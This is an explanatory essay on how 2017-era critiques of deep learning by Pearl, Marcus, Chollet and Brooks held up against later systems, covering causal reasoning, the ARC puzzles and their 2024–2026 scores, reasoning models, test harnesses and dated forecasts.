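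His colleague Adnan Darwiche had made a similar distinction the year before, between fitting a function and building a model, in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (Darwiche, 2017). His example is a device in which someone blows air into a balloon, which lifts a lever. One can measure the lever's height for many amounts of air and fit a curve that predicts it for any other amount. The curve is useful, but one needs to know how the device works to explain why the height doesn't rise in proportion to the air, or to predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon.

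Darwiche also described Pearl's comparison between a map and a list of turns. A list gets a driver to one destination as long as every road is open, whereas a driver with a map can deal with any combination of open and closed roads. Preparing a list for every combination would be hopeless, because even 100 streets can be open or closed in 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways.

Darwiche was surprised that so many tasks in recent years had not needed a model. He thought functions were good enough for recognizing speech and objects, partly because people had lowered their standards. Early researchers compared machine translation with a professional's work, but someone reading a French web page is happy to get the gist. Darwiche left open how much further functions could go, including whether any function of a practical size could play Go well without search. AlphaGo Zero gave a partial answer three months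 later. Its network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was rated nearly as high as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion.

He also asked whether a deep learning system could pass a middle-school science test set by the Allen Institute for AI. Many questions on such tests are about what will happen if someone does something. In 2019 the institute's own program, Aristo, correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam, largely thanks to pretrained language models.

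### What text and action add

The weak point in Pearl's argument is the premise that networks learn only from passive observation. That was true of the image classifiers of the time, but a language model also learns from what people have written about the results of their actions. A medical journal reports how many patients recovered after receiving a drug in a randomized trial, and a repair manual explains what happens when someone loosens a certain screw. By Pearl's own rule, a system with such information can answer questions about doing. Text also contains the knowledge missing from the hospital's table. A sentence such as "doctors gave the drug to the sickest patients" is enough to show which formula applies.

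Systems can also act for themselves. Pearl accepts that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things, and that planning programs learn them by carrying out actions. AlphaZero tried moves and learned from the results. A coding agent, a language model that can write and run programs, may run a controlled experiment by changing one line and rerunning the tests to find out whether that line caused the fault, which gives it information about the effects of an action.

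Pearl's mathematics is sound, but his conclusion doesn't follow for current systems. He showed that passive data lacks some information, which leaves open whether a network can use that information if it gets it.

Experiments on small networks suggest that a fitted function can contain a model. The Manhattan taxi models are close to a direct test of Pearl's map example. Their training only required them to output the next turn, so it was function fitting in Darwiche's sense. The model trained on shortest routes behaved like a list of turns and usually failed after detours, while the one trained on random walks formed a nearly complete street map and used it.

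The difference in training also fits Pearl's theory. Shortest routes show only what a good driver does. Random walks resemble a randomized trial because the turns are chosen without regard to whether they are sensible, so the data include the results of turns no good driver would make. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games had a better model of the board than the one trained on tournament games.

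The planetary networks are a less favourable case. A law of gravity can be used to answer questions about doing, such as how the force would change if a planet were twice as heavy. The network that Vafa and colleagues tested predicted orbits without learning such a law. Liu and colleagues' network did learn to represent the force from simulated orbits alone. But the simulation had no hidden confounders, and the researchers had chosen restrictions that made the force useful for prediction, so its success doesn't show that passive observation is enough in a hospital.

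It is hard to tell whether a large language model has worked out a cause or remembered it. Current chatbots can explain confounding and solve problems like the one about the drug, but many textbooks in their training data contain similar explanations and solutions. A better test would use an invented drug with unfamiliar side effects, or put the system in a strange environment and let it choose its own experiments. A model that does well on known causes could still fail such a test, and scientific work depends on finding causes that nobody has written down.

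Pearl also thought that coping with changed conditions requires a causal model, because correlations don't show which parts of a system have changed. In his December 2018 Nautilus essay, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, Marcus described an image classifier that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow. Snow often appears with snowplows, but it isn't part of what makes something a snowplow. Researchers can teach a network this difference without giving it an explicit causal model, by showing it snowplows in summer. Recolouring and cropping training pictures does something similar, since it changes one feature while the label stays the same, but someone has to think of the change first.

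### Marcus's ten limits

Marcus's January 2018 critique was the broadest of the three. It covered ten limits of deep learning, but he traced most of them to one cause, which he illustrated with his 1997 experiments.

He had trained small networks to copy a number, so that the right answer to 12 is 12. The networks received each number in binary form, with one input unit each for 8, 4, 2 and 1. He trained them only on even numbers. They copied new even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one, giving 14 for 15, for example. They failed because gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit it comes from. The input unit for 1 is always off for even numbers, so the weights leading from it never change during training, and the output unit for 1 learns to stay off. Adding more units or layers doesn't help, because they get no information from that input either.

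Marcus concluded that networks can fill in gaps between their examples but can't go beyond the region the examples cover, which he called the training space. His argument then continues:

1. Language and everyday reasoning constantly lead outside any training space, because people can say and do indefinitely many new things.
2. Symbolic programs don't have this problem, because they apply operations to variables. The equation *f = ma* holds for values that nobody has tried before.
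3. So human-level AI needs symbols as well as deep learning.

The table lists his ten limits. The evidence in the last column comes from 2025 and 2026 experiments described in earlier sections and from what current systems visibly do.

| Limit | What Marcus had in mind | Evidence from 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger for data | A person can learn a new word from one definition | Partly overcome. Language models can use a word defined once in a prompt, but their training takes vast amounts of text. |
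| Shallow learning that transfers poorly | A Breakout program failed when the paddle moved | Persists in some networks. One that predicted orbits almost perfectly could not give a consistent law of force. |
| No natural way to handle hierarchy | Sentences contain clauses within clauses | Depends on training. Small transformers coped with new combinations of verbs when their examples were varied enough. |
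| Trouble with open-ended inference | Readers combine several sentences with background knowledge | Much reduced. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 80 on two tests of combining passages, but under 40 when look-alike text was present. |
| Lack of transparency | Developers can't interpret millions of weights | Somewhat reduced. Anthropic's method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts its researchers tried. |
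| Poor use of prior knowledge | Nobody could simply tell a network Newton's laws | Much reduced, since a prompt can state the laws. But models often misapplied concepts that they had defined correctly. |
| Confusion of cause and correlation | Growing taller doesn't teach children words | Reduced where text or experiments supply the causes. Discovery of new causes is less certain. |
| Reliance on a stable world | Google's flu forecasts failed when conditions changed | Partly overcome. Models can search for recent facts, but search made answers worse when the sources were noisy. |
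| Answers that can't be fully trusted | A network took a toy turtle for a rifle | Persists. Image classifiers trained to resist alterations still failed on larger ones. |
| Difficulty of reliable engineering | Developers can't guarantee results on new data | Persists. Imitating worked examples lowered one small model's score with distractors and raised another's. |

None of the ten limits Marcus listed has disappeared, and the last two have changed least. Most of his headings contain the words "thus far", and the list accurately described the networks of 2017.

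Marcus's paper did less well at predicting what deep learning could become. The limits he took as a sign that AI needed entirely different tools, those on inference and prior knowledge, have shrunk a great deal. He gave three examples of questions that people answer without training. Who is taller, Prince William or his baby son? Could a polyester shirt go in a salad? If someone pushes a pin into a carrot, which one has a hole in it? As far as he knew, nobody had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning. Current chatbots easily answer all three and similar new ones.

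He had considered the method that made the difference. His paper discussed networks that learn without labels by predicting the next frame of a film. He thought this useful, but expected the resulting systems to need as much data as before and to make no progress towards open-ended inference. Language models learn from text in the same way, and they do need as much data as he expected, but they have made progress towards open-ended inference.

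Marcus's explanation of the failures has held up better than his list of them. The SCAN networks trained on "jump" only in isolation failed for much the same reason as his networks did with odd numbers. He recognized that developers could avoid some failures by widening the training space, but he thought this would work better for pictures than for language, and he greatly underestimated how much internet text would widen it.

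### The debate with LeCun

Marcus wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, which he called "a power screwdriver in a world in which we also need hammers". He recommended combining it with symbolic methods, learning more from psychology and setting harder tests, such as having a robot assemble furniture from the instructions.

Marcus's best-known opponent was Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks and directed AI research at Facebook. The two had debated in New York on 5 October 2017. According to the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness's announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, the question was whether AI needs a lot of built-in machinery for particular domains. Marcus thought it did, while LeCun expected general learning mechanisms to matter most. The debate was one source of the paper in which Marcus (2018) argued that AlphaZero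 had not started from a blank slate.

Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) described the quarrel that the critique started on Twitter. Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine learning researcher, objected that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings from inputs to outputs. He pointed out that a translation network represents the source sentence in memory before writing the translation, and does better than any symbolic program ever had. LeCun agreed, said the paper contained "exactly zero" valuable recommendations, and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning, which needs labels.

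Marcus had discussed learning without labels, so the charge of confusion was unfair. But most of his evidence came from networks trained on labels or game scores, and LeCun had identified where the progress would come from. Synced also reported that LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had agreed at a conference in October 2017 that deep learning research was no longer on the fast track, so Marcus and LeCun were not simply a pessimist and an optimist.

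In November 2018 Marcus welcomed an interview in which Bengio said he wanted to extend deep learning to reasoning and causality, and the dispute resumed. The Next Web's *World renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* (2018) quoted LeCun as saying that something was obviously missing, since deep learning existed and human-level AI did not, and that deep learning would be "part of the solution". Marcus could have agreed with that, but the two disagreed about what was missing. Marcus promised to eat his hat if someone showed him a deep network that could "invent math and astronomy", but didn't specify whether proving a new theorem would be enough.

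By 2022 the disagreement had narrowed. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but that networks could learn to do so. They advised readers not to mistake hurdles for walls, since deep learning had overcome many hurdles before. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, called this a major concession, but replied that past success doesn't guarantee future success and that the same problems always remained. Minerva, a language model for mathematics, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. He agreed that symbol manipulation might be learned, but thought that either it or something that leads to it must be built in. In his experiments, infants picked up abstract patterns from very few examples, which suggested to him that people start with such machinery.

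LeCun has since become a leading critic of language models. NYU (2026) summarized a January interview in which he warned that the industry's focus on them was leading to a dead end. In April, Brown University (2026) reported that he wanted systems that could predict "what the world is going to be after you take an action" and plan using those predictions. This is close to Pearl's second level. LeCun thinks such systems must learn from video, audio and scientific data as well as text. After a company announcement involving LeCun, Marcus claimed vindication for himself and Pearl in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*.

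The claim is only partly justified. LeCun now shares Marcus's doubts about language models, but he arrived at them differently. In 2022 Marcus himself said their main difference was over how much structure to build in, with LeCun preferring systems that learn as much as possible for themselves. LeCun's doubts about language models don't show that Marcus is right on that question.

### Are systems that run code the hybrids he asked for?

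Many current systems combine a language model with programs that follow exact rules. The model may write a short program and run it in an interpreter, which carries out the instructions one by one. It may also write a mathematical proof in a formal language and pass it to a proof checker, which accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules.

These tools do what Marcus wanted symbols to do. A network that has learned multiplication from examples may get large numbers wrong, but a model that writes "a * b" and runs it gets the right answer for any two whole numbers that fit in the computer's memory. One line of code solves his problem of copying odd numbers. The tools also help with the limits that have changed least. If a proof checker accepts a proof, it doesn't matter that an unreliable network wrote it, provided the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

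Marcus counts any system that uses both symbols and neural networks as a hybrid, even if it learned to use the symbols. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that AI companies have quietly adopted symbolic methods while still claiming in public that scaling alone will work. His example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he treats such systems as evidence that hybrids are a stronger starting point, though not yet general intelligence.

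But this definition of a hybrid excludes very little. In his Nautilus essay he observed that virtually all the world's software operates on symbols. An image classifier that opens a garage door when it recognizes a car would therefore be a hybrid too. AlphaGo was already a hybrid in 2016, and Darwiche praised it for that. If nearly every useful product counts, the success of hybrids is not evidence against people who expected progress from larger networks.

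The division of labour also differs from the one Marcus proposed in 2018. He wanted deep learning to handle perception, at which it excelled, and symbolic systems to handle inference and abstraction. In a coding agent, the network does much of the abstract work by interpreting the request, choosing a method and writing the program, which the interpreter then runs. Writing a correct program for a new problem is a way of manipulating symbols, and the network learned to do it mostly from examples.

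Giving the same model the same problems with and without its tools can show how much the symbolic part contributes. A large difference in choosing a method or planning a proof would be better evidence for Marcus than one in long multiplication, which would be unsurprising because people use calculators too. In the SCAN result of 2022, the separate program only expanded repetitions, and the language model did the rest.

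How hard the hybrids were to build matters more for the pace of progress. Interpreters and proof checkers had existed for decades. Once language models could write code, developers could connect them to these tools without a new theory of how symbols and networks fit together. Even if Marcus was right that AI needed symbols, that need was a poor reason to expect a long delay.

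## Chollet's claim of local generalization and the ARC puzzles

François Chollet also expected that AI would need to combine neural networks with programs. He was an engineer at Google and had written Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. In July 2017 he published two posts on the Keras blog, one about what deep networks could not do and one about what might come after them. Two years later he built a public test of the ability he thought networks lacked. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since reported their models' scores on it.

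### Uncrumpling a ball of paper

Chollet (2017), in *The limitations of deep learning*, described a network as a chain of geometric transformations. A photograph is a long list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space that has one dimension for each number. Each layer of the network shifts, stretches or folds this space a little:

$$f(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x)) \dots)$$

Here *x* is the input and each numbered *f* is one layer. The whole transformation has to be smooth, because backpropagation works by computing slopes. Chollet compared the data to two sheets of paper, one red and one blue, crumpled together into a ball. Each sheet is one class of pictures, and training finds a series of small movements that uncrumple the ball until the two colours are separated.

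He thought most useful programs could not take this form. One of his examples was sorting a list. A few lines of code can sort a list of any length by repeating a comparison as often as necessary, whereas a network with 20 layers performs 20 steps however long the list is. He also wrote that nobody could train a deep network to turn a new product description into a program, even with millions of descriptions and the finished code for each. He expected more layers and more data to ease these limits only superficially, which is the pessimists' third premise.

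### Landing a rocket on the moon

Chollet used the term "local generalization" for what networks do. They handle inputs close to their training examples, but their outputs soon stop making sense as the inputs become less familiar. People are capable of "extreme generalization", which means adapting to radically new situations with little or no new data.

Chollet gave the example of choosing launch settings that land a rocket on the moon. A network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, whether it learned from labelled examples or from rewards. Engineers can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts, because they can reason about launches that nobody has tried.

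AlphaZero's need for millions of practice games and the SCAN networks' failure with "jump twice" fit this account. So does the Transformer that predicted orbits without finding a consistent law of gravity. However, Liu and colleagues' later version did represent the gravitational force. It was still a smooth transformation, so smoothness can't have prevented the first one from finding the law.

### Models that resemble programs

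Chollet's second post, *The future of deep learning* on the Keras Blog, was a forecast that he called completely speculative. He expected future systems to combine networks, which supply intuition and pattern recognition, with program-like parts that supply reasoning, search and memory. AlphaGo was an early example, but programmers had written its search by hand. He thought training might produce the program-like parts of later systems as well.

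Recurrent networks suggested a way to get there. A recurrent network applies the same smooth transformation repeatedly in a loop. But programmers fix the loop in advance, and only a list of numbers passes from one step to the next. Chollet wanted networks that could also use "if" statements, create variables, store information and sort lists. Over time, a system would save useful routines in a shared library and assemble new programs from them.

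He also expected a revival of program synthesis, in which a computer searches through possible programs until one fits a set of examples. Suppose the examples turn 2 into 5, 3 into 7 and 10 into 21. A search that tries short formulas will soon reach "double it and add one", which turns 1,000 into 2,001 even though the largest number in the examples was 21. A network that fits a curve to the same three points would not necessarily give 2,001.

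Programs of this kind do not change smoothly, so Chollet thought backpropagation alone would no longer be enough to train them. In a December 2017 remark that Marcus quoted, he said he saw diminishing returns in vision and speech, but he did not predict that progress would stop.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet turned his distinction into a test in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy skill with enough data or build it in by hand. Intelligence, by his definition, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

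$$\text{intelligence} \approx \operatorname*{average}_{\text{tasks}}\; \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty is higher when the training examples reveal less about what the test will require. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and become equally good at chess, the one that played fewer games counts as more intelligent. Chollet defined the quantities in his formula using the lengths of the shortest possible programs. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so the formula serves as a guide for designing tests.

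Chollet designed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair has thin green lines on a black background. The second has the same lines, but the black cells inside every closed loop are yellow. The solver then gets a new grid with different lines and must produce the matching second grid with every cell correct.

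Most people see this rule quickly. A system that compares grids cell by cell has trouble with it, because one gap in the side of a large loop changes the correct colour of every cell inside. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, numbers and shapes, so wide reading is no advantage. Nearly every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver has to learn each one from about three examples. Chollet kept some puzzles secret for testing.

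### Five years of low scores

Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. GPT-3 solved none of them in 2020 and GPT-4o solved about 5 percent in 2024, although OpenAI had trained the later model with far more computation. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20 percent without a neural network, by searching through combinations of handwritten operations on grids. This method was close to the program search Chollet had recommended.

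Scores jumped in December 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's model o3 solved 75.7 percent of a set of hidden puzzles, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded and which runs contests based on the puzzles, tested the preview and joined OpenAI's livestream to present it. ARC Prize initially estimated that the smaller run cost about $20 a puzzle. If cost rises in proportion to computation, the larger run cost more than $3,000 a puzzle.

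### How a model learns to reason at length

o3 is a reasoning model, which means that its developers trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Training starts with an ordinary language model that has learned to predict text. The developers then give it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming problems. The model makes several attempts at each, and training makes the successful chains of steps more likely:

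$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R - \bar{R})\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{attempt} \mid \text{problem})$$

*θ* stands for the network's weights and *p* for the probability that the network writes this attempt. *R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *R̄* is the average over all attempts at the problem. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each successful attempt has a weight of +0.75 and each failed one has a weight of −0.25.

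OpenAI has not published the full details of o3's training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero only for correct answers and for keeping to a required format. During training, the share of problems from a mathematics competition that the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Its chains of reasoning grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this.

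The image classifiers of 2017 passed each picture through their layers once. A reasoning model also passes its input through a fixed number of layers to choose each word, but then it adds the word to its input and runs again, thousands of times if necessary. It can write down a possible rule for a puzzle, check the rule against the examples, find a mismatch and try another. The text serves as its memory. GPT-3 could already run in this loop, but later models were trained to make good use of it.

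### Harder puzzles and training for the test

In 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but more complex puzzles. The version of o3 that OpenAI sold to the public had solved 53 percent of the original puzzles with a medium amount of reasoning, but it scored 3.0 percent on the new ones.

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Date | Score (percent) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3.0 | |
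| Winner of the 2025 contest | late 2025 | 24 | limit of about $0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | 37.6 | $2.20 |
| Poetiq's system, using Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | 54 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 92.5 | |

The contest entries worked on a separate set of hidden puzzles and had a budget of $50 for 120 of them, as ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, called the "refinement loop" the defining theme of that year's contest. In such a loop, a system proposes a program for one puzzle, uses feedback to find its errors, and improves it step by step. Poetiq, an AI company, put such a loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to ARC Prize, this raised the model's score from 31 to 54 percent, but at well over ten times the cost.

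Training aimed at the test could explain some of these gains. OpenAI had included about three quarters of the public training puzzles in the training of the o3 preview. That was allowed, since those puzzles exist for practice, and the test puzzles followed different rules. But a developer can also use a computer to generate thousands of similar puzzles. A model trained on enough of them no longer faces a distribution shift on the hidden puzzles, and by Chollet's formula its experience should count against it. Test scores don't show how much of this practice a model has had, and companies rarely publish it.

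The public o3's fall from 53 to 3.0 percent suggests that the earlier scores overstated how well such models adapt. But the new puzzles were also meant to be harder, so the drop doesn't show how much of the earlier success came from practice. If specific practice fully explained the later gains, a test in a different format should have set the models back for a long time.

### Games without instructions

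ARC Prize released such a test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each control does, infer what counts as winning, and then plan its moves. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline, so trying everything at random scores poorly.

At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100 percent for people and 0.26 percent for frontier AI. A revision of its technical paper the next month listed a score of 0.50 percent for the best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The human figure means that people can solve every game, but an average person would score lower. OpenAI later estimated from the game records that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent.

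GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly mastered ARC-AGI-2, scored 7.8 percent on the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. After every move, ARC Prize's harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some short notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

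OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its objection was reasonable, because a person playing one of these games remembers why he made his last move. ARC Prize also has good reasons for its minimal harness. The harness puts every company's model under the same conditions, and a general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves, while its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods to preserve reasoning and summarize. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for OpenAI's next model, from September 2026. The table shows four of the model's six settings for how much it reasons. Each cost is for a complete run of the test, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

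| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard (percent) | Score, Provider Adapter (percent) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Sol's 7.8 percent should be compared with 62.7 percent, since both scores come from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared it with Astra's 99.9 percent instead. Even so, the best score on the Standard harness rose from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in about six months. Whatever developers had done to prepare their models for coloured grids, the change to games did not hold them back for long. They could have trained on similar games in the meantime, so these scores don't rule out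 practice as part of the explanation.

### Fewer moves, higher bills

Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, and by one measure Astra was more efficient than people. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and used the median number of actions among those who completed each level as the human baseline. Astra, at its maximum setting with the Provider Adapter harness, needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games.

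The measure counts only experience within the game and leaves out everything Astra had learned in training, which Chollet's formula would include. A person also brings years of experience to a new game, but has read only a tiny fraction as much text as Astra.

Astra was much less cost-efficient. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. For the price of Astra's 99.9 percent run, it could have paid for almost 1,500 attempts, far more than the number of games in the test. Prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall quickly, so the cost matters more for what people can afford to use now than for what models will be able to do. In both harnesses, the most expensive run in the table was the one without extended reasoning, and it scored below the best run.

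OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The ARC-AGI-3 games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most work outside a test. ARC Prize had also said at the launch that a near-perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

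### Did the critics or the networks win?

The case for Chollet starts with the years of low scores on ARC. Developers made language models vastly larger between 2020 and 2024, but scores rose by only about five percentage points. They rose sharply once models began to search for an answer while working on the puzzle. Chollet had allowed for this in a comment reproduced in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, where he wrote that language models can't adapt to novelty, at least until someone uses them "in a search loop" or something similar.

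The models also write notation and code that resemble the programs Chollet had in mind. While playing, Astra invented a compact notation for each game's rules, the positions of objects and the order of its planned moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards. It then added modules for combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The first ARC Prize award for open-source work on the games went to a small language model that plays by writing and running Python.

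The case against Chollet is that nobody built most of this into the networks. His second post explicitly applied its considerations to every kind of machine learning, including learning without labels and learning from rewards, the two methods that produced reasoning models. He expected systems that backpropagation could not train by itself, but backpropagation still computes every change to current models' weights. He also thought that giving networks built-in loops and other programming tools would be much more practical than generating source code directly, which is what current models do.

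His prediction about software has fared worst. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 started with an empty folder and was asked to design a prototype operating system. It coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days, and the result boots on a laptop. This is the company's own account, and unlike the network in Chollet's example, the agents could test their code as they went. But a 2017 reader of his post would not have expected trained networks to do anything like this.

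Chollet was partly right about training too. Backpropagation can't pass through the abrupt choice a model makes when it picks a word, but training with rewards gets around this. He had listed certain reinforcement learning methods among the ways to train program-like systems. He had also hoped that such systems would be learned with little human involvement, so networks learning to search for themselves is consistent with his overall forecast, though it contradicts his view of what kind of network could do it.

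The Poetiq result shows that an added search loop can help a great deal, but Astra's results show that it isn't always necessary. In ARC Prize's two main harnesses, Astra had no search program and could not run code, so it had to do any searching or planning itself. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning set to "none". It could still build on earlier parts of the game, so the score didn't come from a single pass through the network, but it is hard to attribute it to long deliberation before each move.

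Local generalization therefore accurately described networks that map an input to an output in one pass, but it didn't reliably predict what the same kind of network could do once trained to use its own output as a workspace. Chollet's textbook still makes the broader claim in a chapter from a later edition, Manning's *The future of AI*, which describes deep learning models as "big parametric curves" that struggle to adapt to novelty. The 2026 ARC scores are evidence against applying that claim to all systems built from deep networks, at least for small worlds with fixed rules.

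## Forecasts made around 2017 and how they turned out

Chollet described what networks could not do and later built a test for it, but he attached few dates to his views. Judging whether a view on understanding helped anyone predict the pace of AI requires forecasts that events could contradict, and others from the same period that took no view on understanding. Some critics made forecasts of the first kind by reasoning from what networks lacked. For the second kind, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error rates fall as data grows, and another group asked hundreds of machine learning researchers to predict dates.

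### A breakthrough and diminishing returns

Constantin expected that if human-level AI arrived within about a hundred years, a conceptual breakthrough would be the reason. She would be wrong only if someone reached human-level AI by enlarging and slightly modifying the networks of 2017. Nobody has indisputably done that, so the forecast stands. But it was little help in predicting the pace of progress, because it fits a breakthrough in 2019 as well as one in 2110.

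In December 2017 Chollet made a remark, quoted by Marcus, that was closer to a claim about pace: vision and speech had reached diminishing returns. Results on ImageNet partly support this. The lowest error rate fell by about 23 percentage points between 2012 and 2017, from about 40 percent to about 17 percent, but by only about 8 points in the next five years, to 9 percent in 2022. Proportionally, though, the error rate roughly halved in both periods. The remark also covered only vision and speech, where deep learning had already succeeded, whereas many of the largest later gains came in language and programming.

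### Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks took more risk. He is a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In September 2017 he published *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, an essay on why people expect too much too soon. One mistake he described is inferring broad competence from performance on a single task. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can assume they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether anyone can eat one. A program that produces the same caption may be unable to answer either question. Brooks also warned that exponential trends can stop and that new technology takes longer to spread than people expect.

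On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. The table lists some of his predictions about AI and robots, with his latest verdicts.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A generally accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Came true in 2023 with language models |
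| A conversational agent with long-term context that doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory version not before 2023, products in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory version not before 2026 | None demonstrated so far |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | Correct, judged early |
| A robot that carries parcels from a van to inside the front door | Products not before 2028 | Correct, judged early |
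| Dexterous robot hands, generally available | Between 2030 and 2040 | Open, with very slow progress |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well" and, if anything, had been too optimistic. In mid-2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven predictions dated 2026 to 2028 ahead of time because he saw no chance of the events happening before those dates, which left 19 predictions open.

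The form of the predictions makes this record look better than it is. A prediction that something won't happen before 2028 is wrong only if it happens before then, so a forecaster who chose late dates for everything would score well. Brooks's dates were still useful, since he was often answering company executives who promised the same things much sooner.

Brooks's verdict on language models is his most doubtful. He asks himself whether he saw them coming and answers "No and yes." He had no idea that the next big thing would be language models, but he had predicted that it would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that somebody had already published the idea behind it. The Transformer paper had indeed appeared when he made the prediction. But he was predicting something beyond deep learning, and language models are deep networks. By its original wording, the prediction is still open until 2027.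 Someone who read it in 2018 and expected another method to displace deep learning would have been badly prepared for 2023.

In January 2026, Brooks marked his own prediction about conversation as too optimistic because language models keep no record of a conversation beyond the text they are given, and need some extra mechanism for long-term memory. Developers have already added such mechanisms. ChatGPT, for example, has been able to save notes about its users since 2024. But Brooks doesn't think this work has yet produced an agent that talks as if it understood how people's lives continue from day to day.

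Brooks's predictions about robots have done best, but they depended only partly on his view of what machines understand. He attributes the slow progress mainly to engineering problems, such as hands, force sensing and materials, that he thinks machine learning will not solve. He says he based his dates on 42 years of watching how fast research ideas, publicity and products move. Someone with no opinion about whether networks understand anything could have made the same judgement from that history.

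### Yudkowsky on not knowing how

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to study the risks of advanced AI, criticized the whole practice of inferring dates from present difficulties. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is about AI with abilities as general as a person's. He listed three reasons that the heads of laboratories gave for thinking such AI was decades away:

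- They did not know how to build it with present tools.
- They found even present results very hard to achieve.
- They worked with AI systems every day and could see how stupid the systems were and how little common sense they had.

The third reason is the judgement about understanding. Yudkowsky thought that none of the three said much about timing.

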